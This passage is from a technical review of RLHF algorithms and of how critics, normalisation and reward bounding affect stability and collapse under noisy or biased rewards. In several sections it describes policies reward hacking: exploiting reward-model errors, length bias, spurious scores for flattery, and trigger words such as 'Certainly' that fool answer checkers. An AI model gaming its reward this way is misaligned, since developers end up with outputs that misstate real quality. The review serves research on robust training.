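The best evidence for this view comes from Gemma2-9B. Both methods with a critic ended with a win rate of zero, while the win rate of GRPO, which has no critic, declined only slightly late in training. PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate on this model, so the learning rate can't explain the difference between them. PAR, which bounds the reward between 0 and 1, prevented both collapses but changed little under GRPO. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that PAR helps largely by stabilising the critic.

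The Llama3.1-8B results count against this view. A2C, which has a critic, stayed stable even on raw scores. GRPO has no critic, yet its win rate fell by 16 points while its proxy reward kept rising, so a critic can't have caused that decline. PAR reduced the decline, leaving GRPO with a win rate near 0.62, so bounding the reward can help even when there is no critic to stabilise. However, GRPO's policy learning rate was 20 times A2C's and 10 times PPO's, so its policy may have moved further towards the reward model's errors.

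Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse under any method, even though PPO and A2C also trained it with a critic on raw scores. GRPO reached 0.84 without PAR and 0.81 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on 256 prompts. Fu and colleagues suggest that earlier training on reasoning had made this model less sensitive to reward shaping, but they didn't test this. A2C's learning rate was one fortieth of GRPO's, which may also explain why A2C didn't improve.

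These results fit a narrower claim, that critics contribute to collapse. Reward hacking still raises the proxy reward, whereas in a collapse the proxy reward falls too. None of the four GRPO runs on raw scores collapsed, but three showed some reward hacking. Even this claim needs a cleaner test, because GRPO differs from PPO in more than the critic. For example, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which caps any advantage at 2 in the groups of five used here.

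### The case for dropping the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF doesn't have the high variance in returns that critics were designed to reduce. In traditional reinforcement learning, returns vary a great deal because a randomly initialised policy tries very different actions and collects rewards along the way. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible next tokens, and apart from the KL penalty, the reward arrives only at the end of the response. They therefore treat the whole response as a single action and see no need to estimate the value of unfinished text.

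REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, weights the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's score minus a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, but it can't remove the arbitrary offset that a reward model may add to the scores for each prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) removes this offset by comparing responses to the same prompt, and it doesn't need to keep a critic in memory.

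In the paper's experiments with Llama and Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation, a basic policy-gradient method had win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's, and RLOO also beat PPO on every dataset and model. These tests used learned reward models, so they apply directly to RLHF. But the paper's "vanilla" policy gradient uses a learned baseline for each partial response, which is effectively a critic. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against PPO's bootstrapping and clipping than against critics, and RLOO's results are better evidence for removing the critic.

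The paper also describes RLOO as relatively robust to reward noise, but the comparison was with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response in each group. RAFT is easy to beat on robustness to noise because a single spurious high score can determine which response the policy is trained to imitate.

Dropping the critic has drawbacks too. Group-based methods have to sample several responses per prompt, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks. They also can't assign credit to individual tokens, and one outlier can distort the advantages of its whole group. Other researchers have therefore tried to repair the critic instead.

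### Best Practice Critic Optimization

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) built their method (BPCO) by fixing one failure at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound algorithm should reach a reward of nearly 100%. They tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to detect overfitting.

| Change | How it works | Result in the small test |
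|---|---|---|
| DPPO | Limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio | Stable at $\lambda = 1$, unstable at 0.99 |
| Bounded values | Keeps the critic's predictions within the reward's range | Stable at 0.99 |
| Full-return targets | Trains the critic on the final reward | Steadier and faster learning |
| Raw advantages | Removes normalisation within each batch | Similar reward, less overfitting |
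| Privileged input | Gives the critic the reference answer | Faster learning, earlier overfitting |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ | Moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer responses | Less overfitting than at 0.99, faster learning than at 1 |

The first change replaces PPO's usual policy clip, which lets a token's probability rise from 0.8 to 0.96 but only from 0.001 to 0.0012. Divergence PPO (DPPO) allows the same absolute change for both tokens. Standard PPO collapsed in this test even at $\lambda = 1$, and changing the clip was enough to prevent the collapse, so an unstable PPO run doesn't prove that the critic is at fault.

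To bound the critic, the team passes its raw output $z$ through a curve that levels off at both ends of the reward range:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

With rewards of 0 or 1, the critic's usual linear output had produced predictions below 0 or above 1. These predictions were certain to be wrong, because the expected return must lie between 0 and 1.

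Full-return targets also make explained variance less misleading. Developers often judge a critic by this measure, which is the share of variation in its targets that it predicts. With bootstrapping, those targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions. In the test, the critic was partly predicting its own output, so explained variance rose almost to 1 while policy training remained unstable.

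Removing batch normalisation matters most near the end of training. As the policy approaches the best it can do, its advantages should shrink towards zero. Dividing them by their standard deviation scales them back up, along with the noise in them.

For a response of length $L$, the last change in the table sets the policy's $\lambda$ to

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the surprise at the last token reaches the first token with a weight of about 8%, however long the response is. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the weight would be 37% after 100 tokens but 0.004% after 1,000.

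Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with two alternatives on about 40,000 mathematics problems. One was Dr.GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt. The other, like BPCO, had full-return targets and length-adaptive $\lambda$, but it used an unbounded critic and normalised advantages. All methods used DPPO and the same total number of responses. BPCO, with one response per prompt, did better than both. In a version of BPCO whose critic received the reference answer, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, while restoring normalisation made only a modest difference.

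On two larger models, each with 30 billion parameters, BPCO beat the alternative critic. It outperformed the group-based method on one and roughly matched it on the other.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, with another language model grading each answer against a written rubric. BPCO learned faster than both alternatives, but the group-based method eventually caught up. Showing the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but didn't improve the policy.

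### EasyPPO

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) traces instability to two features of the critic's training data. The first is the treatment of responses that hit the length limit, which developers often leave out of training because their rewards are unreliable. Suppose half of a policy's responses finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the other half are truncated and get 0. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.8, so a finished response with an average reward has zero advantage. A critic trained on all responses predicts 0.4, so the same response has an advantage of +0.4.

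EasyPPO therefore leaves truncated responses out of the policy update but keeps them for the critic. Let $C$ be the event that a response finishes, $V_C$ the average reward of finished responses and $V$ the average over all responses. For an accurate critic and a response treated as one action, the expected policy update is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_C - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C).$$

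The second term rewards finishing as long as finished responses score higher on average. When the team left truncated responses out of both updates, nearly all responses eventually reached the length limit, even as the rewards of those that finished improved.

The second problem is that returns vary more on some prompts than on others. For a prompt $x$, if the critic's output is a weighted sum of features $h$, the average squared size of its output-layer gradient is

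$$\|h\|^2\Big[\big(V_\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)\Big].$$

As predictions improve, the first term in the brackets shrinks and the variance becomes the larger term, so prompts with noisy returns dominate the update. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's returns. It also splits each batch into four smaller ones and clips the critic's gradient separately for each. With a maximum gradient length $c$, one outlier can change the average clipped gradient by at most $c/2$, compared with $2c$ for an undivided batch. The $c/2$ bound assumes the critic's weights stay fixed across the four steps.

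The team tested EasyPPO on FrontierCS, a set of programming problems with graded scores, on AIME 2024, and on Search-R1, where models answer questions using a search engine. VAPO builds on Yuan and colleagues' fixes to the critic, and HL-Gauss PPO's critic predicts a distribution over possible returns. The table gives each method's best validation score out of 100.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
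|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, truncated responses kept for the critic only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its auxiliary loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO gained 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points over PPO, which the paper's abstract reports as relative gains of 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%. On AIME's 30 problems, 1.5 points is less than half a problem. The larger benefit was stability, since every other method collapsed on at least one task. In a repeat on FrontierCS, none of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs that changed only the treatment of truncated responses did. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

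An ablation provides the most direct evidence that a critic can cause collapse. With four small batches and no weighting by standard deviation, performance collapsed and didn't recover. Adding the weighting, which affects only the critic's loss, prevented the collapse. Smaller batches were harmful without it because each one averages out less noise.

These experiments also weaken Ahmadian and colleagues' claim that variance is a minor concern. All PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$ and one policy update per batch, so the critic's errors couldn't enter through bootstrapping. Standard PPO's performance still fell to nearly zero on Search-R1. Variance may matter more in these long tasks than in the dialogue and summarisation tasks that Ahmadian and colleagues studied.

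### What may not carry over to learned reward models

Qi and colleagues tested BPCO on verifiable and rubric rewards, and Zhou and colleagues tested EasyPPO only on verifiable ones. BPCO requires rewards with a fixed range, which a learned reward model doesn't have. If developers set the critic's range from −1 to 2 for the eight-response example, the outlier's advantage would still be at least 7.0, and BPCO doesn't normalise it afterwards. Bounding the reward first, as PAR does, would give BPCO the range it needs.

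Full-return targets are unbiased only as estimates of the proxy return. If one response in eight keeps receiving a spurious 9.0, BPCO's critic will learn to predict 2.0, just as an ordinary critic does. EasyPPO's weighting slows this. The outlier raises the standard deviation of the eight scores from 0.11 to 2.65, which cuts the prompt's weight relative to other prompts by a factor of about 24. But the weighting doesn't change the prediction that minimises the loss or the outlier's advantage in the policy update. It also gives less weight to hard prompts where a rare high score is deserved, and it doesn't correct for a bias that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

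The treatment of truncated responses also depends on the reward model. A verifier usually gives a truncated response a low reward, but a reward model may give it an erratically high one. If truncated responses score higher on average, $V_C - V$ is negative and EasyPPO's update discourages finishing. Penalising truncated responses, as Lambert recommends, would avoid this.

Stable training is also a less reliable sign of success when the reward is learned. In verifiable tasks, a rising reward usually means more correct answers. With a learned reward, a steadier critic may let the policy exploit the reward model's errors for longer. Llama3.1-8B similarly exploited such errors under GRPO without training collapsing.

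## The view that the critic can filter the error

BPCO and EasyPPO stabilize the critic, but they still train it to predict the full proxy return, including any spurious reward. Other researchers want a critic that leaves the spurious reward out of its predictions, so that less of that reward reaches the policy.

### What a critic could add

A reward model gives a 300-token response a single score, while a critic makes 300 predictions, one for each token. The critic uses the same weights for every response, so it can average out reward noise across similar responses. A score that nothing in the text explains may also have little effect on its predictions. If one response scores 9.0 and hundreds of similar ones score about 1.0, a critic that can't memorise the exception will keep predicting about 1.0.

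A baseline cancels out on average, so such a critic can change the average update only when $\lambda$ is below 1. Tokens far from the end then receive little of the spurious 8 points, but the last token still receives all of them, so filtering mostly confines the error to the end of the response.

This kind of filter does not remove length bias, because the last token of a complete response is its end marker. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 per token, and the average response has 95 tokens and scores 1.0. A critic that ignores length predicts 1.0 for every response. An equally good response that stops after 75 tokens scores 0.8, so its end marker gets an advantage of −0.2. The end marker of one that stops after 115 tokens gets +0.2. Training therefore discourages stopping early, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

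The critic would also need a source for its better judgement. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* points out that RLHF yields no new reward signal once developers have collected the preference data. It concludes that training a reward model and then deriving a critic from it is equivalent, in terms of information, to training a critic directly on the preferences. If that is right, the rewards alone can't teach a critic which part of a score is deserved. The critic's design has to make it ignore part of the score for some other reason, such as limited memory, knowledge of language or deliberate pessimism.

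### VRPO: limited memory and knowledge of language

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, restrict how much information about the text the critic can use. An ordinary critic computes its prediction directly from a hidden state $h$. In VRPO, an encoder first turns $h$ into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of several numbers, then draws

$$z = \mu(h) + \sigma(h)\cdot\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

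A small network predicts the return from $z$ alone. The critic's loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the information in $z$:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(z) - G)^2\big] + \beta_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

The penalty is zero if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every text, but then $z$ is pure noise. To pass on anything about the text, the encoder has to shift the mean or shrink the spread, and either change raises the penalty. Researchers call this an information bottleneck.

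A simple case shows what the bottleneck removes. Suppose a normally distributed feature accounts for a variance $v$ in the return. Reducing the critic's error on this feature to $D$ requires $\tfrac12 \ln(v/D)$ units of information, so the loss is

$$D + \frac{\beta_z}{2}\ln\frac{v}{D},$$

which is lowest at $D = \beta_z/2$. If $v$ is smaller than that, the critic does best to ignore the feature completely.

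With $\beta_z = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.05. A bonus of 0.3 for bullet points, present in half of all responses, contributes a variance of 0.0225, so the critic would ignore it, along with any real merit of the same size. But if flattery appears in one response in eight and earns a spurious 8 points, it contributes a variance of 7.0, and the critic would keep it almost in full. The bottleneck selects features by how well they predict the proxy return, so it is better suited to removing noise than to removing a large recurring bias. InfoRM uses a similar penalty in the reward model, and its policy ended up far below the others in the CausalRM experiments.

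VRPO's second component keeps the critic's hidden states tied to the language of the response. A frozen output layer from a language model turns each hidden state into a distribution $P_t$ over possible tokens. Two further terms enter the critic's loss, each with a weight of 0.5:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{ent}}} H(P_t), \qquad L_{\text{ppl}} = -\sum_{t \in T_{\text{ppl}}} \log P_t(y_t).$$

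The first term reduces the entropy $H$, which measures how uncertain the distribution is. The second makes the token that occurred more probable. Both apply only to the more uncertain tokens, about 80% of the total. Zhu and colleagues argue that noisy rewards make a critic worse at identifying important words and that these terms prevent this. However, neither term measures quality, so fluent flattery can satisfy both.

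The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using the majority vote among the model's own answers as a noisy label. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 42.4% with both components, 38.5% with only the bottleneck and 39.3% with only the language terms. Neither component alone beat ordinary PPO, the method they were supposed to improve, which reached 39.5%. The team describes the components as working together because each alone improved on the starting model's 37.4%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so small differences are unreliable.

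In a larger test with Qwen3-8B, VRPO averaged 38.14% over seven mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 34.55% for PPO. λ-GRPO, which has no critic, came close to VRPO, averaging 37.47% in one of the paper's tables and 37.95% in another.

The team also tested directly whether VRPO gives high advantages to the right words. GPT-4o picked out the keywords in each answer, and the team measured what share of them were among the 20 tokens with the highest advantages. The share was 24.0% with PPO and 26.8% with VRPO, a small difference that is weak evidence that the critic filters out errors. VRPO did better on all four mathematics sets, but PPO did better on two of the three science and factual sets.

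### Robust Bellman PPO: the lowest of several predictions

A critic can be made pessimistic without using any knowledge of language. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) built such a critic in *DVPO* as a comparison for their own method and called it Robust Bellman PPO. Several output heads each predict the return at every token, and the critic uses the lowest prediction both as its estimate and in its training targets. The idea comes from robust reinforcement learning, which optimises for the worst case.

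Suppose three heads predict 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 after an outlier has raised the third prediction. Their average is 1.4, so a sound response that scores 1.2 would get an advantage of −0.2. Using the minimum, 1.0, would make the advantage +0.2. This protects the response only when the heads disagree. If one response in eight keeps scoring 9.0, all three heads will learn to predict 2.0, and the minimum will also be 2.0.

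Taking the minimum also makes the critic's predictions too low when nothing is wrong with the rewards. If three heads have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest prediction is 0.42 too low on average. With bootstrapped targets at $\lambda = 0.95$, 5% of that error enters the targets at each token. The underestimate grows by 0.021 per token going back from the end of the response, or about 2 points over 100 tokens.

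In the DVPO experiments on mathematics and science, this critic did slightly better than PPO when trained on mathematics (36.0% against 34.7%) and slightly worse when trained on science (36.2% against 37.3%). In dialogue, its policy stopped following the required output format, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't score it. They blame the pessimism, which discards information about unusually good outcomes. However, they wrote this version themselves, and a better implementation might have scored higher.

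### DVPO: 200 quantiles at every token

DVPO's critic predicts a whole distribution of returns. A quantile is a cut-off in that distribution, and the return falls below the 10% quantile one time in ten. Each of three heads predicts 200 quantiles at every token, and the critic averages their predictions. For the eight scores in the running example, a well-fitted critic would place 25 of the 200 quantiles at 9.0 and the other 175 near 1.0.

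To compute an advantage, DVPO applies generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to each quantile separately and then averages the 200 results. GAE only adds its inputs and multiplies them by constants, so averaging the quantiles first would give the same answer. The policy therefore receives the same advantage as it would from an ordinary critic that predicted the distribution's mean. In the example, that mean is 2.0, the same as for a critic that has fully absorbed the outlier. Predicting a distribution can help the critic learn, but it removes a spurious reward only if the training losses shift the mean.

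The main loss is a form of quantile regression that uses the Huber function. Seven further terms shape the distribution, and the most distinctive treats its two ends differently. With $\theta$ for the predicted quantiles and $\theta'$ for their targets, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta) - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta')\big) + \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{Var}_{\text{high}}(\theta') - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{high}}(\theta)\big).$$

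Each variance is computed over the 20 quantiles at one end of the distribution. The first part contracts the lower tail when it is wider than the target's, and the second expands the upper tail when it is narrower than the target's. Zhu and colleagues intend this to suppress noisy low values while preserving signs of unusually good responses, although spuriously high rewards also affect the upper tail.

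Under the published equations, observed rewards can widen the upper tail through the main loss, but not directly through the expansion term meant to widen it. Each quantile's target is its prediction plus its advantage. At the last token, this sum equals the observed score for all 200 quantiles, so the target has no variance and the expansion term is zero. At earlier tokens, the target's spread comes entirely from the critic's own later predictions.

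To avoid excessive pessimism, another term penalises the critic when its mean prediction is below the target's mean, but not when it is above. After a spurious score of 9.0, this term strengthens the pull on the critic's prediction instead of filtering out the error.

DVPO's advantage over PPO depends on its settings. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for PPO. The average fell to 37.0% when the team lowered the risk setting from 0.1 to 0.05, and to 37.4% when they raised it to 0.2, so the advantage disappeared. Most of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1 is equivalent to three more correct answers on each of two small mathematics competitions. DVPO averaged 36.6% with the main quantile loss alone, slightly below PPO.

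### VIMPO: a value function inside the policy

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, keep the reward out of the advantage altogether. They call the method critic-free because it derives a value function from the policy's own probabilities. The derivation starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, applied to one token at a time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after choosing token $a$ in state $s$. Then

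$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - \beta \log Z(s).$$

Averaging both sides over the policy's tokens turns the left side into $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s)$ and $Q$ into the value $V(s)$. Subtracting this average from the original equation gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The right side is the advantage. VIMPO therefore uses the left side, calculated for the current policy, as the advantage $A_t$ in an ordinary PPO loss. The reward $R$ enters through a separate value loss, which makes the advantages of a response add up to its reward minus the group's average:

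$$L_V = \tfrac12\Big[\sum_t A_t - (R - \bar R)\Big]^2.$$

Kang and colleagues suggest that this separation makes the method less sensitive to wrong rewards, because the PPO part of the update isn't proportional to each reward. But the value loss trains the same weights as the PPO loss. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and every $A_t$ is zero. The PPO loss then has no effect, and the value loss raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to $R - \bar R$. For the eight scores, $R - \bar R$ is +7.0 for the outlier and −0.8 for the best sound response, the same as with an ordinary critic that predicts 2.0.

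To test robustness, the team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and flipped each correct-or-incorrect reward with 25% probability. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks. The starting model scored 21.1%.

| Rewards | Training | GRPO | VIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Full run | 37.4% | 39.5% |
| 25% flipped | 200 steps | 32.2% | 35.9% |

VIMPO's lead was larger with flipped rewards, 3.7 points compared with 2.1. The two rows also differ in training time, and part of VIMPO's lead after 200 steps may come from its tendency to learn faster than GRPO. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team didn't compare VIMPO with PPO.

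The flips are also a mild error. A correct answer receives an average reward of 0.75 and a wrong one 0.25, so the noise halves the difference between them without reversing it. Rewards cannot exceed 1, and the chance of a flip doesn't depend on any feature of the text. The experiment therefore tests resistance to reward noise but provides little evidence about outliers or reward-model bias.

### Dialogue training with a learned reward model

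The most relevant tests of VRPO and DVPO use a learned reward model and the Honor-Dialogue dataset, in which an AI assistant answers phone calls on a user's behalf. The authors, from Fudan University and the phone maker Honor, built the dataset from real conversations. For VRPO, they trained the reward model on 36,000 labelled examples and the policy on another 80,000 conversations, starting both from Qwen3-8B.

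GPT-4o graded the policies' conversations against a rubric. The overall score averages three measures: whether the assistant completed the task, whether it dealt with the details of the request, and how fluent and coherent it was. On the third measure, company annotators gave 1,110 samples an average of 4.53 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave 4.51. The similar averages are reassuring, but they don't show that people and GPT-4o agreed on individual conversations.

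The table follows the policies during training. The fourth column shows PPO with VRPO's techniques applied to the reward model instead of the critic.

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, modified reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.87% | 85.87% | 85.87% | 85.87% |
| 50 | 83.63% | 88.17% | 85.47% | 88.13% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 81.40% | 81.00% | 88.07% |
| 150 | 39.10% | 52.40% | 55.53% | 85.33% |
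| 200 | 36.27% | 48.07% | 49.77% | 83.77% |
| End | 36.17% | 40.13% | 47.67% | 83.80% |

VRPO prevented the collapse that occurred with both PPO and GRPO, and this effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance. However, PPO's policy at step 50 scored as well as VRPO's best. VRPO's policy got worse after step 100 and finished about 2 points below where it started. As with PAR, the benefit is a longer period in which developers can safely stop training.

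Zhu and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that it is better to correct errors in the critic than in the reward model. But their comparison covers only one way to repair the reward model and omits the strongest ones, which are collecting new preference data and retraining on the policy's own responses.

The team attributes the collapse largely to length. Average response length stayed at 94 to 95 with VRPO but rose sharply with PPO and GRPO. This is the best sign that VRPO resisted a bias, but filtering by the critic doesn't easily explain it, because a reward for length reaches the end marker at any $\lambda$. VRPO may instead have changed the policy more slowly, which would also delay growth in length. Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model would distinguish between the two explanations. The paper's training settings also omit $\lambda$, which determines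 how much the critic's filtering can affect the policy.

### Half a point above no reinforcement learning

For DVPO, the team trained on 50,952 Honor-Dialogue conversations and tested on 3,081, including some from four subject areas left out of training. It compared policies after a limited number of steps because some methods deteriorated badly in longer runs. A follow-up paper, *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), reports the same kind of test after 1,000 steps. DFPO's critic also predicts a distribution of returns, but it generates the distribution by gradually transforming random noise.

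| Method | Critic | Score, limited steps (DVPO paper) | Score, 1,000 steps (DFPO paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 86.26% | 86.26% |
| DVPO | Yes | 86.79% | – |
| DFPO | Yes | – | 87.31% |
| PPO | Yes | 85.20% | 61.55% |
| Reinforce++ | No | 83.85% | 81.15% |
| Dr.GRPO | No | 56.39% | 48.42% |
| GRPO | No | 28.75% | 27.82% |

DVPO scored 0.53 points above the untrained baseline. If the test conversations are independent, the sampling error in each score is roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Results were also uneven across domains, with DVPO gaining 3.2 points in transport and travel and losing 2.6 in healthcare. According to the paper's text, DVPO scored above 85% in financial services, but the table gives 82.73%, below both PPO and Reinforce++.

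Stopping early also hides the difference that matters most for this view. PPO was only 1.6 points behind DVPO after limited training. In the DFPO paper's longer comparison, PPO lost more than 20 points, while DFPO stayed a point above the baseline. That comparison doesn't include DVPO, so it doesn't show whether the 200-quantile critic would have remained stable.

Reinforce++ complicates the case for a filtering critic, because it has no critic and was still about 20 points ahead of PPO after 1,000 steps, though 6 points behind DFPO. It normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. The lack of a critic therefore can't by itself explain GRPO's collapse. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may be partly responsible, because it enlarges small, noisy differences between similar responses. Dr.GRPO omits that division and did better than GRPO, but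 it still collapsed. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GRPO was the method that never collapsed, so results on one dataset may not predict which method will be stable on another.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues published *VRPO* at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They say they are releasing the rubric, prompts and dialogue data, but VRPO does not appear to have public code or an independent replication yet. Kang and colleagues have released VIMPO's code, so others could test it with a learned reward model.

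## Where the four views disagree, and what the evidence shows

GRPO collapsed furthest in the dialogue experiments but held up best in those by Fu and colleagues, so people who favour using a learned critic and people who oppose it can each cite a result. Differences in the studies' rewards, normalisation, critic initialisation and training length explain part of the conflict.

### Does a critic amplify outliers or damp them?

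*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares GRPO and VC-PPO on mathematics. VC-PPO is PPO with Yuan and colleagues' repairs to the critic. The last row of the table gives the paper's averages over three runs. The dialogue scores started at 86.26%, and the science and mathematics scores in the DVPO experiments started at 34.64%.

| Experiment | Source of reward | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | Reward model | Collapse to a win rate of 0 | Slight late decline |
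| DVPO experiments, dialogue, limited steps | Reward model | 85.20% | 28.75% |
| DFPO experiments, dialogue, 1,000 steps | Reward model | 61.55% | 27.82% |
| DVPO experiments, trained on science | Majority-vote labels | 37.34% | 35.77% |
| DVPO experiments, trained on mathematics | Majority-vote labels | 34.72% | 35.28% |
| Yuan and colleagues, critic started from reward model | Answer check | 5.6% | 35.8% |
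| Yuan and colleagues, repaired critic | Answer check | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| *Bringing Value Models Back*, repaired critic | Mathematics tasks | 50.85% | 49.96% |

The type of reward seems to matter more than the presence of a critic. For science and mathematics, Zhu and colleagues rewarded responses that matched the majority vote among the original model's answers. Many of these majority answers were wrong, yet both methods stayed within three points of the starting score. When a reward model scored dialogue, GRPO lost 58 points. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that GRPO can tolerate some kinds of wrong reward.

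Normalisation also makes GRPO unrepresentative of critic-free methods in general, since Reinforce++ did far better in the same dialogue experiments. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes the interaction between reward noise and group-based optimisation as underexplored.

Yuan and colleagues' two rows show that the critic's starting point can reverse the ranking of PPO and GRPO. With a repaired critic, PPO beats GRPO by only 0.9 points in *Bringing Value Models Back*, but even PPO's worst run, which averaged 50.39%, beat GRPO's best, at 50.22%. This suggests that a sound critic does no harm on mathematics, but it doesn't show that the critic filters out reward errors.

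The results also depend on training length. In the VRPO dialogue runs, PPO led GRPO by 33 points at step 100 but by only 4 at the end. Researchers who stopped at step 100 would have concluded that the critic protects the policy.

These results fit the suggestion from the analysis of bootstrapping that a critic damps an error until it learns to predict that error. They don't establish this, because no study varied only the critic under known outliers. A better experiment would run two copies of PPO on the same prompts and add 8 points to 1% of the scores in one copy for 50 updates. It would then stop adding errors and continue training with all four combinations of the two policies and two critics. If the contaminated critic harms the clean policy, the critic has carried the error forward. Swapping critics between two clean runs would measure the harm from the swap itself.

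To detect damping, a third copy would receive the same errors but use a near-exact baseline, estimated from many extra responses to each prompt. If the policy trained with the ordinary critic moves less towards the outliers than the third copy's policy does, the critic is damping them. The test should use both $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, because filtering can change the average update only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

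### Random flips and errors the policy can trigger

Robustness tests often flip a fraction of right-or-wrong rewards at random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and explain why policies can tolerate so many flips. Let $r^*$ be the correct reward, $\tilde r$ the one the policy receives, $\rho^+$ the chance that a wrong answer earns 1, and $\rho^-$ the chance that a right answer earns 0. Then

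$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A baseline removes the constant $\rho^+$, so the flips only multiply the average update by $J$. The 25% flip rate in the VIMPO experiment gives $J = 0.5$. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't account for every way training can fail.

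Now suppose a checker's only mistake is to accept any wrong answer that contains a certain word. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word, $J$ is 0.99 and the checker looks nearly perfect. But a wrong answer with the word gets the same reward as a right one, so as the policy learns to use the word, $\rho^+$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0. With random flips, $J$ stays the same because the wording of an answer doesn't affect the chance of a flip.

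*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this difference on controlled arithmetic tasks. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker but 0.6% when the word "python" triggered a false positive. When the trigger was the opener "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage over honest answers was too small. The damage depended on this advantage and on how often the policy used the trigger before training.

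A systematic error is harmless if the policy can't exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some incorrect programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and the false positives didn't increase over 800 steps.

Published tests of robustness therefore answer different questions:

| Test | Error in the reward | Can the policy earn more by triggering it? |
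|---|---|---|
| VIMPO | 25% random flips | No |
| Li and colleagues, stored scores | One shifted score per group | No |
| VRPO and DVPO, mathematics and science | Majority-vote labels | Only by repeating the wrong majority answer |
| VRPO and DVPO, dialogue | A reward model's own errors | Probably, but nobody measured which |
| Kwa and colleagues | Heavy-tailed bonus for "the" | Yes |
| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* | Trigger words | Yes |

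Most of the evidence for filtering critics involves errors that the policy can't trigger by changing its style. The dialogue tests are more relevant, but they can't show which kind of error the critic resisted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that DVPO can still fail under extreme reward corruption or misspecified supervision. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models reward errors as random flips, also notes that labels from AI systems can introduce systematic biases.

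Bharadwaj and colleagues' results show substantial bias in learned reward models. The policy can exploit even reward noise, because each text's score is fixed and it can keep writing the text with the largest error.

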